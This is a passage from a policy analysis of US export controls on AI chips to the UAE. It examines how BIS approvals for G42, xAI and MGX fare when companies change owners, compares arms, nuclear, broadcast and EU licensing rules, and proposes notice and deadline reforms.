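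BIS can amend the list without warning or put a company on the Entity List, whoever owns it, so ownership protects G42 less than TNW suggests. TNW argues that ownership attracts G42 because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing, and that it turns a licence into a property right. The July rule also requires G42 to become a US company by April but doesn't require it to stay one, so American investors could in principle sell the company back to Emirati owners in 2028 without breaking the condition. BIS could add that requirement in the notice that continues the approval.

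### Subsidiaries that join or leave an American group

The eight American companies' approvals extend to their subsidiaries, so a data-centre company in Dubai can gain or lose access to chips when it is sold, even if the list stays the same. The table shows how the text applies to invented transactions.

| Old owner of the Dubai company | New owner | Access to chips without a licence |
|---|---|---|
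| An Emirati family | Microsoft | Gains it |
| Oracle | Google | Keeps it |
| Oracle | An American company that isn't listed | Loses it |
| Oracle | G42 | Probably loses it |
| Oracle | The UAE government | Probably loses it |

When Microsoft buys the Dubai company, the company becomes an approved recipient on the day the purchase closes and can also use Strategic Trade Authorization from then on. Microsoft doesn't have to get BIS's approval for the purchase or tell BIS about it. If the family had applied for the company to join the list on its own, the Secretary of Commerce would have considered the company's compliance record first. BIS evidently trusts the eight companies to bring whatever they buy up to their own standard, but on the first day the Dubai company may have the same staff, customers and security as it had the day before.

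An Oracle subsidiary loses its approval if an unlisted American company acquires it, even though its owner is still American. If G42 buys it, the new parent is approved, but G42's entry probably doesn't extend to new subsidiaries. If the government buys it, it becomes a state-owned corporation, which the supplement expressly excludes. In each case the supplier needs a licence for any chips it ships after the closing, but the list doesn't show the change.

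The supplement doesn't define "subsidiary". The term covers a company that Oracle wholly owns and excludes one in which it owns 10 per cent, but it is unclear whether it covers a joint venture owned equally by Oracle and an Emirati partner. BIS wrote the 50 per cent calculation in the affiliates rule for restrictions, so neither partner can assume that BIS would use it to extend a benefit. If Oracle held 51 per cent and sold two percentage points to its partner, the venture could lose its approval even though neither company thought of the transaction as a sale of the business. A supplier partway through a long delivery would want Oracle to confirm its stake before each shipment.

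### xAI's entry after the purchase by SpaceX

An approval covers the named company and its subsidiaries, but not its parent company. This matters for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. The list BIS published five months later names X.AI LLC but not SpaceX.

X.AI LLC and its subsidiaries can receive chips in the UAE without a licence. SpaceX and its subsidiaries outside X.AI LLC can't. If SpaceX wanted to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, it would have to put the project in the xAI part of the group or apply for its own approval. The supplier would need a licence to ship to any other SpaceX subsidiary, even though control of the chips would be the same in practice.

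BIS may have intended this, since the group is for AI companies and SpaceX also makes rockets and satellites, to which Strategic Trade Authorization could be relevant. Or BIS may have used the name it knew. Google's entry is similarly limited. It names Google LLC and not its parent Alphabet, so Alphabet's other businesses aren't covered unless Google LLC owns them.

If SpaceX merged xAI fully into itself, X.AI LLC would cease to exist and SpaceX would have no entry to rely on, even though the same people would be running the same machines. Moving xAI's UAE operations to a sister company would create the same problem. SpaceX could avoid the gap by asking BIS to add SpaceX to the list before the reorganisation.

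If SpaceX sold X.AI LLC to another American company, the entry would still name X.AI LLC, and nothing in the text would end its approval. But a subsidiary of X.AI LLC would lose its approval as soon as it was sold separately. The entry therefore protects the company BIS named more than the company that may own the UAE data centre.

### MGX

In the July rule, BIS also discussed MGX, an Emirati AI investment firm that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, but didn't put it on the list. BIS writes in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE.

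MGX's suppliers still need a licence for every export of AI chips that requires one. Morgan Lewis stresses that the promise doesn't itself authorise anything. It isn't in the regulatory text, so BIS could abandon it without amending a rule. But unlike G42's listing, the promise has no expiry date, and MGX doesn't have to become a US company to benefit from it.

The promise covers applications "involving" MGX. That certainly includes applications in which MGX would receive and use the chips, and it might include those in which MGX only pays for chips that another company will use, or owns part of the buyer. If so, an unlisted data-centre company could improve its chances of a licence by bringing in MGX as an investor, and lose that advantage when MGX sold its stake. BIS hasn't said how involved MGX has to be.

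G42 could try the same approach if its listing expires in April. A supplier might apply for a licence to send chips to a project that MGX finances and G42 runs, and cite the promise of favourable review. But BIS would know that G42 was the end user and had missed the deadline, so it could reasonably treat the application as one for exports to G42.

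## How other licensing systems treat a change of control

An exporter of AI chips has to infer from section 750.7 whether its licence remains valid after its customer is sold. Other licensing systems have more explicit rules. Some require a report before or after the sale, and two forbid a change of control until an agency consents.

BIS doesn't have to follow any of these systems when it licenses chips. The State Department's rules apply to arms, the nuclear and radio statutes to licences from two other agencies, and the European rules to European exporters. The special comprehensive licence was a BIS licence, but BIS abolished it a decade ago, and its terms never applied to individual licences. The systems are still evidence of what agencies write when they want a licence to lapse or to continue.

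### Sales of American arms exporters

American companies that make or export military goods must register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that licenses arms exports. Under section 122.4 of the office's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), as reproduced by FindLaw, a registered company must report a change in its ownership or control within five days, in a letter signed by a senior officer. If the buyer is foreign, the company must also notify the office at least 60 days before the sale.

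Section 122.4 requires notice of the sale but doesn't let the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls refuse it. The Directorate can use the 60-day notice period to decide whether the foreign purchaser needs a licence for the military goods or data it would acquire. The company also needs separate approval before it shows the purchaser any controlled technical data, which can be a problem while the two are still negotiating. A filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States doesn't replace the notice, according to an older Directorate web page.

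The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *Form DS-7789 Statement of Material Change* gives percentages for foreign ownership and control, which BIS has never done for a change of ownership under section 750.7. Foreign ownership means that foreigners hold more than 50 per cent of the voting shares. The Directorate presumes foreign control from 25 per cent, unless one American holds at least as much. It can also presume control from a much smaller stake, and its own example is a foreign shareholder with 5 per cent of a company in which 95 Americans hold 1 per cent each. Even a reorganisation within a group can require 60 days' notice, for instance if an American parent puts a Dutch holding company between itself and the registered manufacturer.

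After a merger or acquisition, the resulting company must give the Directorate the number of every licence it still wants to ship under. Any licence it leaves off the list automatically becomes invalid, whereas section 750.7 has no automatic lapse. The seller selects the licences on the online form, and they transfer only if the purchaser accepts the obligations that come with them.

A different rule covers agreements, the approvals under which American companies share military know-how or production rights with foreign ones. The old and new American companies and the foreign party must sign an amendment within 60 days of the notification, or the agreement may become invalid too. The State Department collects these reports partly to make decisions about existing authorisations, and estimates that 698 companies will file them, at two hours each (Federal Register, 2024).

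### Sales of their foreign customers

Suppose the Saudi company had bought military radios instead of chips. It isn't registered with the Directorate, so a sale of the company wouldn't require either notice under section 122.4. The Directorate regulates foreign customers through the licence instead. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *General Correspondence for Amendment of Existing ITAR Authorizations* (2010) sets out the policy. Nobody may transfer a defence article to an end user other than the one on the licence without written approval, and the Directorate applies this rule to a foreign company that changes its name or address, including after a merger or acquisition.

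The foreign company writes to the Directorate itself, whereas under the BIS procedure for name changes the exporter has to write. It encloses an organisation chart and a press release, and it must explain:

- what part the acquirer will play in its day-to-day operations;
- whether the acquirer will have access to American military goods or data, and if not, how the company will prevent it;
- whether any owner comes from a country on the State Department's list of restricted destinations for arms, which includes China.

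The Directorate then decides whether the existing licences can stay as they are or need replacing. Where necessary, it posts a notice on its website for the American companies that hold the licences. One letter can therefore resolve the question for every supplier, but when a chip buyer changes hands, each of its suppliers has to find out and approach BIS separately.

For agreements, the 2010 guidance required an approved amendment whenever the foreign party's ownership had changed. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022) keep that general rule but allow a minor amendment, which needs no further approval, if the Directorate has reviewed the foreign company's letter and agreed.

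It is unclear from either document whether deliveries may continue while the Directorate considers the letter. A cautious exporter would stop them, because the procedure is based on the ban on supplying an unapproved end user. The procedure is also less clear when the foreign company keeps its old name after a share purchase. The guidance is mainly about names, although the prescribed subject line for the letter also includes mergers, acquisitions and reorganisations.

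### The special comprehensive licence

BIS once had an explicit rule on changes of control for both exporters and foreign buyers, under its special comprehensive licence. It introduced this licence in a rewrite of the EAR that it completed in 1997, to replace six older types. The holder could ship many kinds of goods to a set of approved consignees for four years. In return, the holder had to run an internal control programme that BIS approved in advance and could audit.

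The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to the SCL* set out separate procedures for a change in the ownership or control of the holder and of a consignee:

| | Holder changes owners | Foreign consignee changes owners |
|---|---|---|
| Form | BIS-748P, the general application form | BIS-752, the consignee's statement in support of the licence |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 30 days after the change |
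| Contents | The circumstances, such as a merger, and any new people with authority to sign | The same |
| Exporter's part | Files the form | Signs the consignee's form |

In both cases BIS returned a stamped copy and didn't have to approve the change, so the licence continued after the sale. But BIS considered the new owners' reliability and reserved the right to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Because the exporter signed the consignee's form, the exporter would also learn of the sale, which section 750.7 doesn't ensure.

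BIS had stricter rules for name changes than for changes of ownership. A purchaser could acquire a consignee and report it weeks later, but a new name for the holder or a consignee took effect only after BIS had approved it in writing. BIS also had to approve any transfer of the licence and any additional consignee in advance. If the purchaser bought the consignee's assets through a separate company, that company needed approval before it could receive anything.

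The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued fewer than a dozen special comprehensive licences by 2014, according to its *Proposed Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014). BIS estimated that an application took 40 hours, compared with about 44 minutes for the ordinary form. Holders also had to pay for internal audits abroad. Individual licences had become more flexible, with a normal term of four years instead of two. BIS removed the special licence from the Export Administration Regulations on 25 September 2015, and those still in use expired a year later.

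Three holders of the special licence, all in geophysical and seismic technology, commented on the plan. One pointed out that it could amend its special licence without submitting a new application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that section 750.7 already allowed non-material changes to individual licences, and that an individual licence could replicate the features of the special one. But section 750.7 treats a change of ownership as material, so an individual licence can replicate the special licence's treatment of such a change only if BIS writes the old reporting rule into it as a condition. BIS also deleted the definition of "controlled in fact" that had accompanied the special licence. That definition might have helped exporters decide when control of a customer had passed.

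BIS probably added the present text on ownership to section 750.7 in June 2014. If so, the two rules coexisted for about 15 months, until BIS removed the special licence from the EAR. A foreign consignee on a special licence could report its new owner afterwards, while an exporter with an individual licence was supposed to apply again. BIS evidently knew how to write a rule that let a licence continue after a sale, so its decision not to do so in section 750.7 gives some support to the view that the exporter should wait. The special licence is also evidence against automatic lapse, since BIS didn't think a new owner necessarily ended an approval. Neither inference is strong, because BIS had audited the holders of special licences and had more reason to trust them.

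### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, must consent in writing before control of a licence passes to anyone else. It must first obtain full information and find that the transfer complies with the law. The requirement, set out in *Inalienability of licenses* (42 U.S.C. § 2234), covers voluntary and involuntary transfers, whether direct or indirect.

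The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent to both direct and indirect transfers of a reactor license. A transfer is direct when the owner sells the reactor to another company, and indirect when the owner keeps the reactor but comes under a new parent company. The commission's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* reports more than 115 applications between 1999 and January 2020, most of them for indirect transfers that followed mergers or acquisitions higher up in the corporate group. This rule therefore normally applies to share purchases, whereas it is unclear whether the EAR's transfer rule covers them.

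The eCFR's *Transfer of licenses* requires the application to describe the transaction and give much the same information about the new licensee's identity, skills and finances as a first application would. The Commission approves the transfer if the new licensee is qualified and the law otherwise allows it. For an indirect transfer, technical skill is rarely an issue because the same company keeps running the plant. The existing licence continues under the old owner during the review. If the Commission refuses, the parties can't lawfully complete the transfer, so the old owner keeps the reactor.

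The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers a new owner's nationality. When AmerGen, which was half owned by British Energy, took over a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999, the Commission required a plan that left safety decisions to the American co-owner and to US citizens. In April 2026, the Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) relaxed the ban on foreign control, effective 7 July, a date that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed in June. Owners from India and OECD member countries can now hold a majority of an American reactor. The law firm Pillsbury stresses that the Commission must still make a security finding in each case and hasn't explained how it will treat groups that include investors from other countries.

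The Commission also licenses exports of nuclear material and equipment, and those licences are a closer parallel to chip licences. Under section 110.50(d) of its rules (eCFR), a specific export licence can pass to another person only if the Commission approves an amendment. Like section 750.10 of the EAR, this rule covers the company that holds the licence, but not a new owner of the foreign company that receives the goods.

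### Radio and television stations

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applies a similar rule to anyone with a licence to broadcast or transmit. Under section 310(d) of title 47, nobody may transfer a station licence, or control of a company that holds one, until the FCC finds that the transfer serves the public interest. The FCC reminds licensees to check this requirement before any merger or reorganisation.

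The FCC judges the purchaser of a station as if it were applying for the licence. However, under the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions*, the FCC may not consider whether another purchaser would be better, so the station's owner can choose the purchaser and the FCC can only accept or reject that choice.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), broadcasters had to apply at least 45 days before the planned date of an assignment or transfer of control. They used one form to assign the licence to a different company and another to transfer control of the company holding it, with a short form for some cases. For satellite licences, the rule reproduced by FindLaw defines a transfer of control as any transaction that changes who controls the licensee's affairs or who holds a controlling interest in its ownership. Under that definition, an investor would need approval if a shareholders'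 agreement gave it the right to run the company, even if it bought few shares.

Both statutes apply to an American company that needs a licence to keep running a reactor or a transmitter. If a buyer completed the purchase without consent, the agency could act against the business itself. A foreign data-centre company doesn't need a licence to keep running chips it already has, and BIS has no general power to approve its shareholders, so BIS can normally withhold only the next delivery.

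Congress required consent to changes of control in the Communications Act of 1934 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but it put no such clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That omission gives an exporter some basis to argue that a foreign chip buyer's shareholders don't need BIS's permission to sell. It does little to establish whether the exporter may keep shipping after the sale, because the 2018 act leaves BIS wide discretion over the terms of its licences.

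### European dual-use licences

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has no specific procedure for a change of control. An individual licence covers one exporter and one foreign end user or consignee, normally for up to two years. A global licence lets one exporter supply several destinations or end users. National authorities issue both types and can annul, suspend, modify or revoke them, so they can end an approval if a sale worries them, even though the regulation sets no deadline for reporting the sale.

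In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) issues export licences. Licences under the German Foreign Trade and Payments Act cannot be transferred unless their terms allow it. A dual-use licence under the EU regulation also names a specific exporter, so a company that buys the exporter's assets will probably need its own. A share purchase requires no transfer, because the exporter remains the same company. But German exporters of controlled goods must name a member of their senior management as responsible for exports. If a purchaser replaces that person, it must give BAFA a new name, so BAFA may learn of the takeover that way.

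Mergers are harder because, although German company law gives the surviving company all the property and obligations of the company that disappears, it's debatable whether this includes a non-transferable export licence. The surviving company would be wise to ask BAFA for a licence in its own name before shipping.

A German exporter has little guidance when its foreign customer changes owners. It normally holds an end-use statement from the customer, and the company that signed the statement still exists after a share purchase. If the new owner made the statement doubtful, for example by planning a different use for the goods, the exporter would need to ask BAFA.

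### Which features chip approvals share

The table includes individual chip licences for comparison. "Agency" means whichever body issues the licence.

| System | Who must act, and when | Approval in the meantime | If the agency objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms: American exporter | Exporter reports within 5 days after a sale, and 60 days before one to a foreign purchaser | Continues for licences on the new company's list | It can require or refuse licences |
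| Arms: foreign customer | Customer writes to the agency | Unclear | Exporters need replacement licences |
| Special comprehensive licence (ended 2016) | Holder or consignee reports within 30 days after | Continued | BIS could modify, suspend or revoke it |
| Nuclear reactor | Parties obtain consent before | Continues under the old owner | No transfer |
| Radio station | Parties obtain consent before | Continues under the old owner | No transfer |
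| German dual-use licence | No specific rule for a share purchase | Probably continues | BAFA can revoke it |
| AI chips: exporter's licence moves to another company | Exporter obtains consent before | Stays with the exporter | No transfer |
| AI chips: foreign buyer changes owners | Exporter "should" apply again | Disputed, but the exporter should probably wait | No new licence, and BIS can revoke the old one |

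When the exporter's licence moves to another company, chip controls resemble the nuclear and radio systems, because BIS must consent first. When the foreign buyer changes owners, chip controls are closest to how the State Department treats foreign customers. Both agencies have a quick procedure for a change of name and may require a new approval for a change of owner. But the State Department asks the foreign company to explain what the acquirer will do, while BIS leaves the exporter to find out about the sale and decide whether it is material.

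A validated end-user's listing works more like the old special licence, since the company reports a change and the approval probably continues until BIS acts. Under the State Department's rules, an unlisted licence becomes invalid, and the company must give 60 days' advance notice of a sale to a foreign buyer. None of the chip approvals has either rule.

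## Whether an approval should follow the company, its owner or the chips

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FCC judge a new owner before a sale closes. BIS uses several approaches for chips. A validated end-user's listing belongs to a named company, the parent-company test depends on the owner, and the November 2026 control on data centres depends on who uses the machines. Officials, investors and critics disagree about whether the company, the owner or the user matters most, and the argument over G42 involves all three.

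### Leaving the approval with the company

The main argument for letting an approval stay valid after a sale is that data centres are expensive and take years to fill. In a Middle East Institute memo of January 2026, senior fellow Mohammed Soliman estimates that one gigawatt of capacity needs about 500,000 chips. Just Security's figures imply about 350,000. A five-gigawatt campus like the one G42 is building in Abu Dhabi would therefore need 50 to 70 approvals the size of the one G42 received in November 2025. Over that many deliveries, some of the companies involved will probably change owners.

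TNW argues that nobody can finance such a project if the operator has to keep earning its access to chips. Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish its security conditions and define the time between approval and delivery, so that investors can plan. Soliman doesn't discuss takeovers, but a lender would worry about them for the same reason. Suppose a bank lends the Saudi data-centre company $200 million and takes its shares as security. If the company can't repay, the bank sells the shares. If that sale ended the approval, the bank would get less for them, because the company couldn't obtain its last 6,000 chips. The bank would therefore charge more for the loan or refuse to make it.

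The objection to letting an approval follow the company is that anyone could acquire one by buying a company that has it. An approved company would be worth most to a purchaser that BIS would have rejected. BIS could still revoke the approval, but only if it heard about the sale, and section 750.7 doesn't require the chip buyer to report one. This position is hard to defend without a reporting duty, though such a duty would make it reasonable for purchasers like SK Telecom, whose takeover of Hynix gave BIS no apparent cause for concern.

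### Judging the owner

The case for the parent-company test is that an owner appoints the managers, who choose the customers. The test excludes owners from a small group of countries, so a German company can still have a French or Brazilian parent. The condition for G42 goes much further because it requires the company to become American.

TNW concludes that the focus of chip diplomacy has shifted from where processors can go to who owns the company holding them. It expects every national AI company outside the United States to face the same choice as G42 if licence-free access comes to require American owners.

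So far, BIS hasn't asked a Malaysian or Brazilian company to sell itself. In those countries, companies with an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement in exchange for monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian owner can keep the company and let its suppliers apply for licences. But if two data-centre companies in Kuala Lumpur compete for a customer and only the American-owned one can promise chips without a licence, the other's owners have a reason to sell to an American buyer. Governments that regard AI companies as strategic are unlikely to welcome that incentive.

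An ownership test can also miss influence. Microsoft owns only a minority of G42, but it has a board seat and, by TNW's account, the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. A Chinese investor could seek similar rights with a stake too small to make it the parent. Nominee owners are even harder to detect. A nominee holds shares in its own name but votes them on someone else's instructions, so the share register may list only a Singaporean businessman. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and have not publicly established who was behind it, and a chip supplier has far fewer powers than they do.

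BIS expects exporters to investigate any ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, however indirect. For a family company, that might take an afternoon. If several private equity funds own the company, the supplier may have to ask for lists of investors that the fund managers have promised to keep confidential. The work is heaviest for honest customers with complicated shareholdings, and a dishonest customer can avoid it by supplying a false chart that shows a simple ownership structure.

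These are good reasons not to rely on ownership alone, but BIS should still consider it. Otherwise, the Shenzhen group could buy the Saudi company and collect the 6,000 chips. The larger weakness of relying on ownership is that an American parent guarantees little by itself, since an American-owned data centre can rent its chips to the same Chinese customers as an Emirati-owned one.

### Watching the chips and their users

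The November 2026 rule addresses that problem because its control on rented computing power applies regardless of who owns the data centre. Morrison Foerster note that the rule also counts "linked" data centres, which share workloads and data, together. An operator that supplied Chinese companies with 7 million units of processing performance at each of two linked sites would exceed the 12 million threshold, with a total of 14 million.

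A rule about how chips are used works only if someone can find out how they are used. The November rule, for example, exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. A data centre could train a recommendation system one week and a language model the next, and a location check would show the same servers in the same building both times. Regulators would also need information about customers and workloads.

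G42 has published one of the more ambitious plans for supplying it. In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to:

- verify the location of its advanced American chips and who physically controls them;
- maintain a "common operating picture", a continuous view of where the chips are and whether their use is authorised;
- track the use of computing power by cryptographic means, at what it calls the token level.

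G42 didn't explain what the tracking would record or which officials would see the results. It would keep the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a secured computing environment with staff screening, access controls and continuous logging.

The next day, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House hearing. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters. He also called it a pilot "on a voluntary basis".

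The plan was less advanced than this suggested. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports a State Department statement about talks on 26 March. The department described the Regulated Technology Environment as operational but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. A month after Helberg's testimony, G42 had the secured environment but apparently not the live view meant for American officials.

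### When the licence goes, and the oversight with it

The strongest objection to relying on monitoring is that the government needs a legal way to require it. In July 2026, BIS let suppliers ship to G42 without a licence, and so gave up its usual way of imposing security and reporting requirements. Just Security argues that the government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could also make it harder to protect model weights from theft.

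BIS has since regained part of that authority. Under the November control on data centres, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that G42 will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, even though G42 is on the UAE list. But the control doesn't require G42 to report to BIS, screen its staff or secure its buildings.

A contract can fill some of the gap. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42. The US and UAE governments helped negotiate it, but the parties are the two companies. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance. G42 agreed to screen its customers and exclude Chinese entities, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

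Such promises don't depend on a licence, and G42 would ordinarily remain bound by them after a share purchase. However, the companies haven't published the text, which may contain a clause on changes of control. The agreement's main limitation is its scope, since Chavez finds that it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. As of October 2025, the much larger Stargate campus had no equivalent agreement. Microsoft would also have to enforce the agreement against a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

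G42's February plan has less protection than the contract, because a new majority owner could abandon a voluntary programme the day after closing. BIS could prevent this. G42 probably needs a notice from BIS to keep its approval after 6 April 2027, and BIS could make that notice conditional on the monitoring, whoever owns G42 by then.

### The dispute over the UAE rule

The Commerce Department defends the July rule partly as a reward for an ally and partly as a judgement about Emirati export controls. In the Federal Register, BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic goods and notes that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the UAE's ambassador presents the decision as the product of decades of cooperation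 under six presidents.

An efficient customs service is good evidence that chips won't physically leave the country, but weaker evidence about remote use, since a Chinese customer can rent a server in Abu Dhabi without moving any hardware.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, answered this concern in July. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that he called some of the commentary "inaccurate". He also said that Core42 had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that the UAE's new status would not lead it to relax them, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (蕃新聞, 2026). The State Department's remarks in March support the claim that the safeguards exist. Whether they will last is a matter of trust, because Al Kaissi was describing Core42's intentions rather than what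 BIS can require of it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "massive national security risks" from the rule and predicts that companies will build the world's largest data centres in the UAE instead of the United States, according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*.

The prediction about construction looks doubtful while the war with Iran continues. A Just Security article, which also opposes the rule, modelled a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

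They complain that Washington got little in return, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The one promise they mention is that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which they accept would improve oversight. They also expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment. If BIS agreed, it would need to decide what happens to several more lists of approved companies when those companies change hands.

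The most serious allegation concerns World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency company of President Trump's family. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that officials and entities affiliated with the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the company for a 49 per cent stake, four days before the inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, backed the deal. The Democrats count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE.

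Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, called the July rule "corrupt" and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify. She said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal, according to the CNBC story *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). BIS has promised to review MGX's licence applications favourably. The story also reports that MGX used a World Liberty digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

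In a separate letter, House Oversight Democrats asked for a review of whether the sheikh's stake had influenced the earlier chip licences. They also wanted to know whether the White House or the Commerce Department had made the decision, and whether BIS had assessed the effect on national security beforehand.

Helberg rejected the accusation at the February hearing. According to TNW, he argued that the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had, but the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the investment had influenced it, and TNW noted in September that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct.

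The November 2025 approvals give Helberg's answer some support. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund rather than Sheikh Tahnoon's group of companies, received permission for the same number of chips on the same day. The July rule is harder to explain that way, because only the UAE benefited. The UAE's part in the Iran war and the investment are both possible reasons for the difference. A regulation's text wouldn't show which mattered more, so CNBC's observation doesn't settle the question either.

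The dispute makes the vague condition for G42 more awkward to apply. Officials will have to decide whether a particular group of American investors satisfies it. If they accept investors with political connections, critics will suspect favouritism, and the officials will have no published test to cite in response.

### Notice before a sale and a deadline for BIS

BIS could deal with most of these problems without choosing a single basis for every approval. It could start by requiring the chip buyer to give notice 60 days before a planned change of control closes, as the State Department requires of American arms exporters that are being sold to foreign owners. The notice should come from the chip buyer because it is more likely than its suppliers to know about the deal. BIS has no general power over a foreign company's shareholders, but it could write the notice requirement into new licences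 and make it a condition of staying on a list of approved companies.

Early notice would also help with the chips already in the data centre. Under the present rules, the Shenzhen group could probably take control of the Saudi company's 4,000 installed chips without applying to BIS. A licence condition could require approval before a purchaser from a D:5 country takes control of them. Companies would object that a government filing might leak during negotiations, so BIS would have to keep it as confidential as a licence application.

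The notice would do little for the parties unless BIS had a deadline to respond. Soliman points out that a chip has only a short period at peak performance before the next generation arrives. If 6,000 chips worth $180 million lose their value evenly over four years, each month of delay costs $3.75 million. BIS could set a deadline of 30 days, as it did for requests to join the UAE list. That would leave the parties a month before closing to change or abandon the deal.

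The rule would also have to specify what happens if BIS misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an overworked agency could approve a dangerous owner by default, whereas if it counted as refusal, the agency could block a sale by doing nothing. BIS could avoid both results by treating purchasers differently depending on where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Suspension for some purchasers and continuation for others

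Automatic suspension would stop deliveries when a sale closes, until BIS approved the new owner. It would replace the uncertain "should" in section 750.7 with a clear answer, and G42's approval already has a similar provision, under which it ends on a fixed date unless BIS gives notice. However, suspension would interrupt harmless deals as well as risky ones, and a supplier could violate the rule without knowing that its customer had a new owner. BIS could solve the supplier's problem by starting the suspension when the supplier learns of the sale, and by penalising the buyer if it hides the sale.

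To avoid disrupting harmless deals, BIS could let deliveries continue if the purchaser's ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. The list could start with the 19 favoured places in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Country Group A:5 would be less suitable because it now includes the UAE, where most companies still need a licence to receive the strongest chips. The purchaser would have to accept the existing conditions, and a second sale would need another notice. Otherwise, a Japanese company could buy the Saudi company in March and sell it to a Chinese group in June without notifying BIS.

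The table applies these proposals to a purchase of all the Saudi company's shares, with notice 60 days before closing.

| New ultimate parent | The 6,000 undelivered chips | The 4,000 installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Deliveries continue | The company keeps using them under the existing conditions |
| Emirati | Deliveries stop at closing unless BIS has approved the owner | The same |
| Chinese | Deliveries stop at closing, and BIS probably refuses a new licence | The purchaser needs BIS's approval before taking control |

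The Emirati purchaser wouldn't face an interruption if BIS met its deadline and approved the sale. The Japanese purchaser would have to give notice but not wait for an answer, which would make the Saudi company easier to finance. BIS would still have to define a change of control. A reasonable test would be whether an investor holds a majority of the votes or can appoint most of the directors. This would cover some minority investors that a test of share ownership would miss.

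Publishing the standard conditions would help every purchaser, and it is the step BIS could take soonest. Purchasers could learn before signing what reports, staff checks and customer screening they were taking on. BIS should keep details such as the layout of a particular building secret, but it can hardly argue that all conditions must be confidential, because it has already published the standard certifications for H200 sales to China. For G42, BIS could publish its definition of a US company well before April.

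### Who could make the changes

BIS could make most of these changes by regulation or through licence conditions. Companies can ask for a provision on takeovers by commenting on the November rule before the deadline, which Morrison Foerster gives as 19 January 2027. They may need to convince more than one agency, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen that happen before.

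Two prominent 2025 bills in Congress focus on the chips and their use. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. As introduced, it would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips were in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. A share purchase alone involves none of these, so the exporter wouldn't have to report it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over network access to controlled technology. That could limit what a new owner did with the Saudi company's chips from abroad, but it wouldn't determine whether the manufacturer could deliver the remaining 6,000.
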